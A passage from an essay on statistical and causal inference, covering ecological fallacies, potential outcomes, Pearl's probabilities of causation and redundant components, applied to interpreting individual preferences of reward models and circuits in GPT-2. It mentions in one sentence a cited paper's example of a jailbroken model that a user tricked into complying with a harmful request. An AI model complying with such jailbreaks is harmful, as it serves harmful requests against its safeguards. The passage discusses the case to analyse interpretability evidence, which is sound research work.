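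$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_g, w_g \mid X_g, N_g\,] = (\beta_b, \beta_w).$$

They compare this assumption to random assignment in an experiment. If the assumption fails, it may still hold among areas that are alike in other measured respects, which the researcher can control for.

The condition fails in the 1968 presidential election. George Wallace ran as a segregationist, and in a survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina, as one would expect, but more votes in North Carolina. White voters in North Carolina supported him more strongly in counties with larger Black populations, so $w$ rose with $X$ and the regression line sloped the wrong way. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. This control would make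 the condition more believable, but the 1860 share predicts the Black share of the population so well that little variation would remain to estimate from.

In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, King (1997) describes a 1994 court case about Ohio's legislative districts in which an expert witness used Goodman's regression to estimate how Black residents had voted. The witness estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in District 42 had chosen the Democrat. Thirteen of the witness's 23 estimates exceeded 100%.

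King's method combines the two approaches. It calculates the Duncan–Davis bounds for every precinct, then assumes that the unknown pairs of rates all come from one bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. It estimates that distribution from all the precincts together and uses it to find the more likely values within each precinct's bounds. King tested the method on poverty in 3,187 small areas of South Carolina, where the census also published the true rates. Goodman's regression estimated poverty at −20% for males and 50% for females. The true figures were 12.9% and 17.7%, and King's estimates were very close to both.

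In a 1998 review, Freedman and colleagues disputed the broader claim. They found test data on which King's method gave estimates far from the truth, and its diagnostics did not distinguish the good estimates from the bad. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, acknowledged that the review raised interesting issues but objected that it also misrepresented his work.

One part of the difficulty is beyond any diagnostic that uses the totals alone. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let both rates change with the composition of the area, as $b = b_0 + b_1X$ and $w = w_0 + w_1X$ on average. Substituting these into the equation for $T$ gives

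$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid X] = w_0 + (b_0 - w_0 + w_1)X + (b_1 - w_1)X^2.$$

A fitted curve supplies three coefficients, but there are four unknowns, so different combinations of $b$ and $w$ fit the totals equally well, however many areas the researcher has. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimated a range instead of a point. According to the published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, the ranges were about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds on the datasets that passed a screening rule, and contained the truth about 99% of the time. A range seems to me the more honest answer, because the data only partly settle the question.

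Even a perfect method of this kind would recover a rate for a subgroup, such as the share of Black voters who chose the Democrat. It would reveal an individual voter's choice only if that share were 0% or 100%.

### The reverse error

Many researchers concluded from Robinson's paper that only individual data are worth analysing. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* describes how work with aggregate data collapsed after 1950, partly because mass surveys became more common. Sociologist Glenn Firebaugh told Harvard Medical School that readers had overinterpreted Robinson's paper, and that its real contribution was to warn against inference in one direction.

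The opposite error is the individualistic or atomistic fallacy, which ignores the group and explains everything by the properties of individuals. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which includes variables for both individuals and states. Illiteracy varied a good deal between states, and their racial and immigrant composition could not account for the variation. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level associations of illiteracy with race and nativity shrank considerably. Illiteracy was higher in states with Jim Crow education laws, especially among Black residents. These states also differed from the others in other ways, so the model can't isolate the effect of the laws. Still, Robinson's individual-level correlation of 0.203 leaves out state-level factors such as these laws.

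The same mistake is possible with the six preference pairs. Categories with higher average activation have higher average margins, but somebody who looked only within categories would find a correlation of −1 and might predict the opposite.

### Averages over people and trials

Psychologists often have data on individuals but average them anyway, which makes their version of the problem closer to the one in interpretability. Estes (1956), in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*, examined learning curves, which plot performance against practice. Suppose that each learner goes from knowing nothing to knowing everything in a single trial, with a 10% chance of making the jump on each trial. The average over many learners rises smoothly, even though each learner's own curve is a single jump.

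Whether averaging distorts a curve depends on its mathematical form. If every learner follows a straight line $a + bt$, the average is a straight line with the average intercept and the average slope. If every learner follows $1 - e^{-bt}$ and the rates $b$ differ, the average curve has a different form from the individual curves. With half the learners at $b = 0.1$ and half at $b = 1$, average performance is 36% at $t = 1$ and 82% at $t = 10$. A single curve of the form $1 - e^{-bt}$ that matched the average at $t = 1$ would reach 99% at $t = 10$. Estes wanted to keep using group curves because a theory of individual learning implies something about the average, so the average can refute the theory, though it can't show which theory is right.

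A reward model could produce the same illusion. If a researcher weakens one of its components in steps of 10%, and the model's preference reverses on one more of ten pairs at each step, the share of reversed preferences rises in a straight line even though the change on each pair is abrupt.

Molenaar (2004), in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, asked when the variation between people matches the variation within one person over time. In a common example of a mismatch, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying. Molenaar's answer came from the theory of ergodic processes, in which the average across many systems at one moment equals the average of one system over a long time. Psychological data meet this standard only if everyone follows the same dynamics and the statistical properties of those dynamics stay constant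 over time. Differences between people violate the first condition, and learning or aging violates the second.

In *Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the mismatch between group and individual statistics in six datasets with 87 to 94 participants. Each participant was measured as many times as there were participants, so that variation within individuals and within groups could be compared on equal terms. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. A group estimate could therefore be roughly right about a person's average and still give far too narrow a range for that person. Adolf and Fried (2019) replied that ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for carrying group results over to individuals, since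 a particular statistic may agree at both levels even when the whole process does not.

Only half of this applies to preference pairs. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same pair the same margin every time, so there is no variation over time to average. The requirement that everyone follow the same dynamics becomes a requirement that the component work the same way on every pair. Researchers can create variation within a pair by paraphrasing its answers or changing the replacement activation.

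### Categories, averages and single pairs

Some claims about reward models are ecological inferences in Robinson's sense. Suppose a benchmark report lists, for each category of prompts, how often a feature is active and how often the reward model prefers the right answer. Suppose also that accuracy is higher in categories where the feature is active more often. We can conclude that the model is more accurate on the pairs where the feature is active only if we accept Goodman's assumption or something like it. That assumption is doubtful here. If the feature is related to safety, for example, the categories where it is often active, such as requests for dangerous information, may be easier or harder for other reasons.

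The Duncan–Davis bounds also apply. If the feature is active on 80% of a category's pairs and accuracy across the category is 90%, accuracy on the active pairs is at least 87.5%. If the feature is active on only 10% of the pairs, accuracy on those pairs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The safety score that Shi and colleagues gave each feature is also based on totals. Suppose a feature's activations over 100 pairs total 200 on the chosen answers and 100 on the rejected ones. The feature could have an activation of 2 on the chosen answer and 1 on the rejected answer in every pair, or 4 and 0 in half the pairs and 0 and 2 in the other half.

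Reading an average effect into one pair is a different error. It involves no comparison between groups and no second variable, only a mean and one of the values that went into it. Logicians would call it a fallacy of division, which means assigning a property of the whole to a part. The variation between pairs determines how serious it is, and here too there is a bound that needs no further assumptions. If a component's effects have a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $c = \sigma/\mu$ is the coefficient of variation, then Cantelli's inequality gives

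$$\text{share of pairs with } e_k(i) \le 0 \;\;\le\;\; \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

For a coefficient of 0.5, the typical value that Méloux and colleagues found with exact patching, the limit is 20%, so at least four fifths of the inputs must have an effect in the same direction as the average. For component C, whose effect is +10 on five pairs and 0 on the rest, $c^2$ is 19 and the limit is 95%, which is exactly the share of pairs on which C has no effect. Reporting a standard deviation next to each mean therefore gives readers much more information about single pairs than reporting the mean alone.

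These shares work as probabilities for a particular pair only if someone drew the pair at random from the same distribution. Developers rarely choose pairs that way. They investigate a pair because its score looks wrong, which is a reason to expect it to be unusual. A Washington state court considered a similar inference from groups to individuals after the 2004 election for governor. The challengers had identified illegal voters and wanted to assume that those voters had split the same way as their precincts. Christopher Adolph, an expert witness, compared this to working out baseball star Ichiro Suzuki's batting average from the average for the whole Seattle Mariners team. The judge rejected the challengers' argument.

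The court could not see individual ballots, and Robinson's successors, who faced the same restriction, put much of their effort into working around it. Interpretability researchers usually have the effect of every component on every pair they measured, because they needed those numbers to calculate the average. They can look up the effects for any pair in the dataset and run the experiment on a new pair. Readers of the finished paper have only the averages unless the researchers publish the effects for each pair.

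Individual data alone don't establish causation. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief, common in epidemiology, that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than associations between groups. In the six-pair example, the correlation of −1 within categories and the correlation of +1 between them are both only associations. Either could arise if answer length affected both the feature and the margin, and the feature itself had no effect on the margin.

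## What can population data say about the cause of one outcome?

A correlation between a feature and the margin, whether between categories or within them, does not establish what the margin would have been without the feature. Holland (1986) presents the standard statistical notation for such questions in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and credits it to Donald Rubin.

### Two outcomes for every unit

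Holland starts with a population of units, which may be people, plots of land or pieces of equipment. Each unit $u$ could receive a treatment $t$ or a control $c$, so it has two potential outcomes. $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome it would have under the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome it would have under the control. The individual effect is the difference between them, $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. The average effect is the mean of that difference over the population:

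$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_t - Y_c\,] = \mathbb{E}[Y_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c].$$

Holland insists that an effect is always relative to a particular alternative, just as a component effect is relative to its replacement activation.

For a reward model, the unit is a preference pair and the outcome is the margin. The treatment leaves the activation of component $k$ unchanged, and the control replaces it. The individual effect is the component effect $e_k(i)$, and the average effect is the mean $\mu_k$ that circuit studies estimate.

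Researchers can normally observe only one of a unit's two outcomes. Van Buuren's textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* imagines a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new surgery. If Joyce gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four more years but never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe an individual effect. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

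One way around the problem is to assume unit homogeneity, which means that two units would respond identically:

$$Y_t(u_1) = Y_t(u_2), \qquad Y_c(u_1) = Y_c(u_2).$$

A scientist can then treat one unit, leave the other alone, and take the difference in their outcomes as the effect of the treatment on either. Laboratory scientists make the assumption plausible by preparing samples that look alike in every relevant respect, though they can't prove it. The assumption is implausible for preference pairs in general, because every pair would need the same margin.

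The usual statistical approach is to estimate the average effect instead of the individual effect. This requires observing only one outcome per unit, and random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it", to somebody interested in one particular unit.

The average effect applies to every unit if the effect is constant. This assumption is weaker than unit homogeneity, since the outcomes themselves may differ from unit to unit. Of the three invented components, only B has a constant effect, +0.5 on every pair. As a partial check, Holland proposes splitting the population into groups and comparing their average effects. Different averages rule out a constant effect, but similar averages are only weak evidence for one. Component A, whose effect is +2 on half the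 pairs and −2 on the other half, would average close to zero in any large random group. The check would detect this variation only if someone happened to split the pairs by whatever determines the sign.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Holland wanted statisticians to study the effects of causes (what follows if we do something) and leave aside the causes of effects (what brought about something that has already happened). Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that the two need different tools. Their main example is a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish general causation (that Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (that Lipitor caused their diabetes). The court ruled for Pfizer. It was willing to consider general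 causation only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and found no specific causation in the two cases the plaintiffs had picked for close attention.

Dawid and Musio consider Juanita, the woman in one of these two cases, at two moments. Before taking Lipitor, she wants to know how likely diabetes is with the drug and without it. Good data on similar people can answer that, at least in principle. After three years on 80 mg a day, she has diabetes and asks whether the drug was responsible. She now knows that she took the drug and that she has the disease, so only the relation between the two is uncertain.

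To decide whether the drug caused Juanita's diabetes, courts often use the "but for" test and ask whether she would have developed it without the drug. The same two questions apply to a reward model. Asking how much accuracy we would lose by removing a component is a question about the effects of a cause. A developer trying to explain one bad score is instead asking about the cause of an effect, namely whether the reward model preferred this answer because of that component.

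### Necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned the "but for" test into a probability in a 1999 paper. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines three quantities for a cause that is either present or absent and an outcome that either occurs or doesn't:

- The probability of necessity (PN) looks at cases where the cause was present and the outcome occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
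- The probability of sufficiency (PS) looks at cases where both were absent. It is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) covers all cases. It is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

Let $X$ be 1 if the cause was present and 0 if not. $Y$ is 1 if the outcome occurred, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the potential outcomes with and without the cause. Then

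$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y(0)=0 \mid X=1, Y=1), \quad \mathrm{PS} = P(Y(1)=1 \mid X=0, Y=0), \quad \mathrm{PNS} = P(Y(1)=1,\, Y(0)=0).$$

Pearl gives two examples to show why necessity and sufficiency need separate measures. In the first, a shot fired at a person from 1,000 metres will almost certainly miss. If it does kill, the low probability of a hit is no defence, because the victim would be alive without the shot. In the second, a house fire would not have started without oxygen in the room, yet nobody would accept oxygen as the explanation.

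Some components of a network are needed for everything it does, much as a fire needs oxygen. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measures how much each of 1,600 attention heads matters to a language model's decisions about patients' notes, and runs the same procedure at points in the text where the model has nothing to decide. At those points, 309 heads still had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. The paper therefore discounts heads that matter everywhere. Without such a correction, a component can pass the "but for" test on a particular preference merely because the network needs it to do anything properly.

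### Bounds from two success rates

Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, meaning that it gives the higher score to the answer a human judge chose. Replacing one component's activation in a specified way lowers its accuracy to 50%. These two percentages don't establish that the component is responsible for the correct ranking on 20% of pairs.

Take 100 pairs and let $s$ be the number that the component rescues, meaning those ranked correctly with it and wrongly without it. The totals determine everything else in the table:

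| | Correct without it | Wrong without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct with it** | 70 − $s$ | $s$ | 70 |
| **Wrong with it** | $s$ − 20 | 50 − $s$ | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so $s$ can be any number from 20 to 50. The component may rescue 20 pairs and spoil none, or rescue 50 and spoil 30.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, prove the general result. With $p_1 = P(Y(1)=1)$ and $p_0 = P(Y(0)=1)$ from an experiment,

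$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1-p_0).$$

If the presence of the cause is also unrelated to how a unit would respond, as in a randomised experiment, then $\mathrm{PN} = \mathrm{PNS}/p_1$ and $\mathrm{PS} = \mathrm{PNS}/(1-p_0)$. Here PNS is between 20% and 50%, $p_1$ is 0.7 and $1-p_0$ is 0.5. PN therefore means that between 29% and 71% of the pairs ranked correctly with the component would be ranked incorrectly without it. PS is between 40% and 100%. Tian and Pearl also show that the bounds are sharp, so more pairs would not narrow them. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends sharp bounds to causes and outcomes with any number of values, so the same approach would cover several alternative replacements at once.

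The lower bound on PN can also be written as $1 - p_0/p_1$. It exceeds one half when the outcome is more than twice as common with the cause as without it, and courts have often used this doubling as their standard for "more probable than not". But Dawid and Musio point out that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the cause probably wasn't responsible. In the example the ratio is only 1.4, yet PN might still be 71%.

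If we assume the component never spoils a pair, a condition called monotonicity, then $s$ is exactly 20 and PN is a single number, 29%, rather than a range. Monotonicity is sometimes believable in medicine, where one might accept that a toxin never prevents the disease it causes, but it is hard to believe of a component in a reward model. For instance, a component that favours longer answers will rescue pairs where the longer answer is better and spoil some where it is worse.

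More detailed data can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose half of the 100 pairs concern safety. Accuracy on the safety pairs is 100% with the component and 40% without it, and accuracy on the rest is 40% with it and 60% without it, so the overall figures are still 70% and 50%. The component must rescue exactly 30 of the 50 safety pairs, because all 50 are correct with it and only 20 are correct without it. It rescues between 0 and 20 of the other 50, so the total is between 30 and 50, and PN is between 43% and 71%. Dawid and Musio derive bounds of this sort using information about patients, and note that the bounds help even if nobody recorded that information for the patient in question.

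### A dispute about treating patients

Some statisticians think nobody should use such quantities to make decisions. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue the opposite in *Personalized Decision Making*. They describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. A health ministry may not care which is true, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug for pain relief would.

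Mueller and Pearl try to separate such possibilities by adding data on people who chose for themselves. In their main example, men and women have the same results in the trial and differ in a later survey:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug when free to choose | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
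| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| **Saved by the drug** | 28% | 49% |
| **Killed by the drug** | 0% | 21% |

The last two rows follow from the others by subtraction. Men who avoided the drug and survived make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so none of the men who chose the drug would have survived without it. Men who chose the drug and survived make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men. This equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so none of the men who avoided it would have survived on it. The drug saves 49% of men and would kill the 21% who avoided it and lived. In this case, population data are enough to determine how many men fall into each group, though a trial alone would not be.

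Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They object that potential outcomes which nobody can observe together may not exist unless the world is fully deterministic. They also doubt that the trial and the survey would ever cover similar enough people. For example, the arthritis trial TARGET had two nearly identical sub-studies, but their patients differed at the outset, and outcomes differed between the sub-studies even among patients who took the same drug.

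Their main objection is ethical. Suppose a doctor counts a death caused by the drug as three times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. Since 3 × 21% is more than 49%, the doctor withholds the drug from men, and 21% of them survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, argue more generally that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives special weight to counterfactual harm will usually let more people die.

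Mueller and Pearl reasonably reply that knowing about the harm gives doctors a reason to look for a marker of the men at risk. If doctors could identify those men and withhold the drug only from them, 70% of men would survive. Dawid and Senn would also welcome such a marker, but would treat it as an ordinary measurement on the patient. In this example, asking each man whether he would choose the drug would be enough. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that much of the disagreement comes from an unequal comparison, in which only the counterfactual analysis uses the survey. It proves that the two analyses always agree on whether a treatment does harm when they use the same information.

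I think Dawid and Senn have the stronger argument about choosing a treatment. A developer deciding whether to delete a component permanently faces a similar choice, and if only accuracy matters, comparing 70% with 50% is enough to decide. Explaining one preference is different because it is a question about the cause of an effect. Even Dawid, writing with Musio, accepts that such questions require counterfactuals, although population data can only partly answer them.

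### Running the network twice

Dawid and Senn allow one exception, for systems that are fully deterministic and completely understood. In such a system, both potential outcomes can be known in advance, and the average effect for a given set of background facts is the individual effect. They consider such cases "very special and atypical". A reward model is one of them, at least for this purpose, because its developers have every weight and can compute what it would do, even though nobody understands it as completely as interpretability researchers hope to.

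Holland had described the conditions under which one unit can reveal both outcomes. The response must not depend on when the experimenter measures it, and the first measurement must not affect the second. Holland's example is a light switch, which one can flick on and off to see what it does. A network with fixed weights meets both conditions better than most light switches. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, chance enters only when somebody samples the inputs or the interventions. (Rounding can vary slightly between hardware setups, which could matter for a margin very close to zero.)

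Pearl's procedure for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the unobserved background conditions from the evidence. The second changes the cause, and the third computes the outcome under the same background conditions. For a patient, abduction is the hard part, since no doctor knows everything that determines a recovery. The procedure is almost trivial for a network, because the background conditions are the prompt and the two answers, which are in the file. Dawid objected that it makes no sense to give a joint probability to two outcomes that nobody can measure together. Pearl replied that each outcome comes from its own modified copy of the model, and that both copies share the same background. A developer can run both copies of a network, while the copies of a patient are imaginary.

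In the example, then, the developer scores all 100 pairs with the component intact, scores them again with its activation replaced, and counts. The result might be:

| | Correct without it | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with it** | 35 | 35 |
| **Wrong with it** | 15 | 15 |

The component rescues 35 pairs and spoils 15, so PN is 35/70, or 50%. The bounds are no longer needed for these pairs and this replacement. The count usually requires no extra computing, because anyone who measured both accuracies on the same pairs has already run each pair twice, and lost the four numbers only by adding them up. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) keeps them. For each example given to a vision-language model, it records whether replacing certain components disrupts the original answer and whether restoring them recovers a correct one, then counts the examples that pass both tests.

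The developer can also look up any single pair. If pair 17 is one of the 35 that the model ranked correctly with the component but incorrectly with its replacement, the component was necessary for that correct ranking, given this replacement. The 50% is the probability that the component was necessary for somebody who knows only that the ranking was correct.

Papers on circuits sometimes call a component "necessary" based on its average effect, which is weaker than being necessary for each outcome. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component necessary if replacing it with its average activation brings the expected gap between a right and a wrong continuation close to zero. Suppose the gap is 4 on every sentence, and the replacement leaves it at 4 on half of them and changes it to −4 on the rest. The expected gap is then zero, so the component counts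 as necessary, even though replacing it changed nothing on half of the sentences.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against moving from averages to single prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They also write that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is too pessimistic for claims about replacing a specified activation, because a researcher can verify them with a second run. In their own example of a jailbroken model (one that a user has tricked into complying with a harmful request), they treat such a result as good evidence about that one run. The warning applies more strongly to claims about concepts, because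 a researcher who wants to test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful must first know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

Some reward models write out a judgment before scoring. If they choose their words at random, the same pair may get different verdicts on different runs. Pearl shows that when a model specifies only probabilities for each case, the probability of causation no longer has a unique value. A developer can restore determinism by using the same random numbers in both runs. But the developer is then choosing what the two runs share, and another way of turning random numbers into words could give a different answer.

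### Which alternative, and for which pairs?

The table of 35, 35, 15 and 15 applies to only one replacement activation. Suppose a pair has a margin of 3, and a component's effect is 4 when its activation is replaced with zeros but 1 when it is replaced with the component's activation from the other answer. The component was necessary for the preference in the first comparison but not in the second, and both results are correct. Dawid and Musio find the same ambiguity in Juanita's case, where the alternative to three years on 80 mg might be no drug, a 40 mg dose, or two years of treatment. A court has to decide which comparison the claim is about before data can help.

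A claim about one outcome also depends on what stays fixed. Dawid and Musio describe how American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by concealing the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and longer lives might have cost the health services more. The claim therefore makes sense only if one imagines people who were healthier but lived no longer than they actually did. According to Joshi and colleagues, claims that a component was necessary must also specify what stays fixed. In the earlier example of two components, overwriting A lowered the score by only 0.9 because B compensated for most of the loss. With B held at its original value, the same overwriting would have lowered the score by 3. The choice of what to hold fixed matters most when several components could each have supported the preference.

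Replacements can also put the network into states that no text would produce, which makes it unclear what the second run shows about the first. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) avoids this by changing the input and letting the unchanged network compute all the activations, so they are consistent with one another. But changing the input can change many components at once, so the result no longer isolates one of them.

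None of this helps with pairs that nobody has run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a causal question as being about a network together with a distribution of inputs, and the 50% in the example similarly describes 100 particular pairs. Applying it to a new pair requires assuming that the new pair is like those 100, which Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. They needed this assumption for Juanita because nobody could go back and withhold the drug. A developer who has the new pair and the weights can run the pair twice instead. Someone who has only the published accuracies must assume exchangeability and also accept a range of 29% to 71%.

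## What explains one preference when several causes would each suffice?

A component may have contributed to a preference even if replacing its activation leaves the pair's margin unchanged, because something else may then produce the same margin.

Philosophers distinguish two such situations. In overdetermination, several causes operate at once and each would have been enough. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives the case of Jane and Julie, who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Bob would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, yet both women caused his death. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

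In a reward model, overdetermination would involve duplicate components. Suppose two attention heads both detect that an answer cites a source, and a later MLP sublayer raises the score by the same amount whether it receives one signal or both. Removing just one of the heads would then leave the score unchanged.

Preemption takes the form of backup components, which act only, or much more strongly, when another component is missing. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name (indirect object identification, or IOI). Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the name to the output, and researchers have identified eight others as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three name movers reduced the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups roughly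 tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### Mueller's argument

Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the "but for" test of causation behind most interpretability experiments, a form of which the philosopher David Lewis developed. Researchers usually apply the test by altering one component at a time. If two components are each sufficient, altering either one alone doesn't change the output, so the experiment finds neither. Testing every combination would find them, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional component. Mueller adds that the omissions may be systematic, since a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

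In cases of preemption, Mueller expects single ablations to find the primary component and miss the backup. This is too optimistic, because a backup that compensates fully will hide the primary too. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that noising gave GPT-2's name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which ranks the backups above the primary components.

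Mueller also points out that dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the score, while A has almost no effect on the score because it also triggers something that cancels B's influence.

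Components with little effect on the output can still be needed to explain how the network reached it. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for finding the next item but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features for particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences.

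Redundancy may rarely hide a cause completely. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar jobs usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for redundancy by sorting the connections in GPT-2 small into three types of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Removing one connection to an OR gate changed the output little, whereas removing one connection to an AND gate changed it about as much as removing two. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. This is good evidence of redundancy, although the test doesn't distinguish duplicates from backups. ADDER gates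 contributed considerably more to the output than the other two types, which supports Mueller's caveat. The proportions of the three types varied with the method used to find the circuits, so they don't establish how common redundancy is.

### One example, four answers

Suppose components A and B send signals $a$ and $b$ to a later component, which passes on the larger of the two. The margin is

$$m = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 3,$$

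and removing a component sets its signal to 0.

Single ablation gives both components an effect of 0, because removing either leaves the margin at 3. Joint ablation, which removes both at once, takes the margin to 0, an effect of 3. The single effects add up to 0, so the whole margin is in the interaction between A and B:

$$I_{AB} = e_{AB} - e_A - e_B = 3 - 0 - 0 = 3.$$

(Contributions to the final sum would not help here, since only the later component writes to the score.)

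Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among the players who produced it. To calculate them, one removes the components one by one in every possible order and averages the drop each component causes. Removing A first lowers the margin by 0, and removing it second lowers it by 3, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[m(a,b) - m(0,b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[m(a,0) - m(0,0)\big] = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(3) = 1.5.$$

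B also gets 1.5. The values add up to the margin, but they can be identical for very different mechanisms:

| Rule for the margin | Removing A alone | Restoring A alone | Removing both | Interaction | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), with a = b = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| a + b, with a = b = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| min(a, b), with a = b = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |

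The rows correspond to the OR, ADDER and AND gates. "Restoring A alone" means starting with both components removed and putting A back, which is denoising. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects. Reporting the two effects separately distinguishes all three rules. Chen and colleagues recommend using both methods because noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates.

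Denoising and noising can give very different results in real networks. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of 2.58 by denoising and 0.29 by noising for the same name mover head in GPT-2 small. The two methods' rankings of attention heads correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by one word, but at only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI, where the prompts differed more. The paper proves that the gap is small when the two inputs produce similar activations. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ by much more than a word, so large gaps are likely in reward models too.

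The Halpern–Pearl definition gives a verdict instead of a number. It concerns actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of factors caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The factors and the outcome all occurred.
2. Changing the factors would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at the values they actually had.
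3. No smaller set of factors meets the first two conditions.

The outcome here is a positive margin. Changing $a$ alone does not prevent it, but changing $a$ and $b$ together does, so the two components are jointly the cause and each is part of a cause. Two older versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, also allow some variables to take values they did not actually have. Under these versions, the preference depends on $a$ when $b$ is set to 0, so A is a cause by itself, and so is B by the same reasoning. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. He doubts that anyone can prove one definition right, and aims to show that his is useful.

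Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. If the forest-fire model has separate variables for a fire started by lightning only, by the match only, and by both, then the lightning and the match each become full causes, even under the newest version of the definition. A neural network has thousands of intermediate activations, so representing it with more variables could also turn parts of causes into full causes.

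For a developer, the most useful answer is that A and B together produced the preference and that either would have been enough. A developer could misread an effect of 0 as meaning that A played no part, or a share of 1.5 as meaning that removing A would halve the margin.

### Freezing the backup

Halpern's version handles preemption by holding fixed what the backup actually did. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

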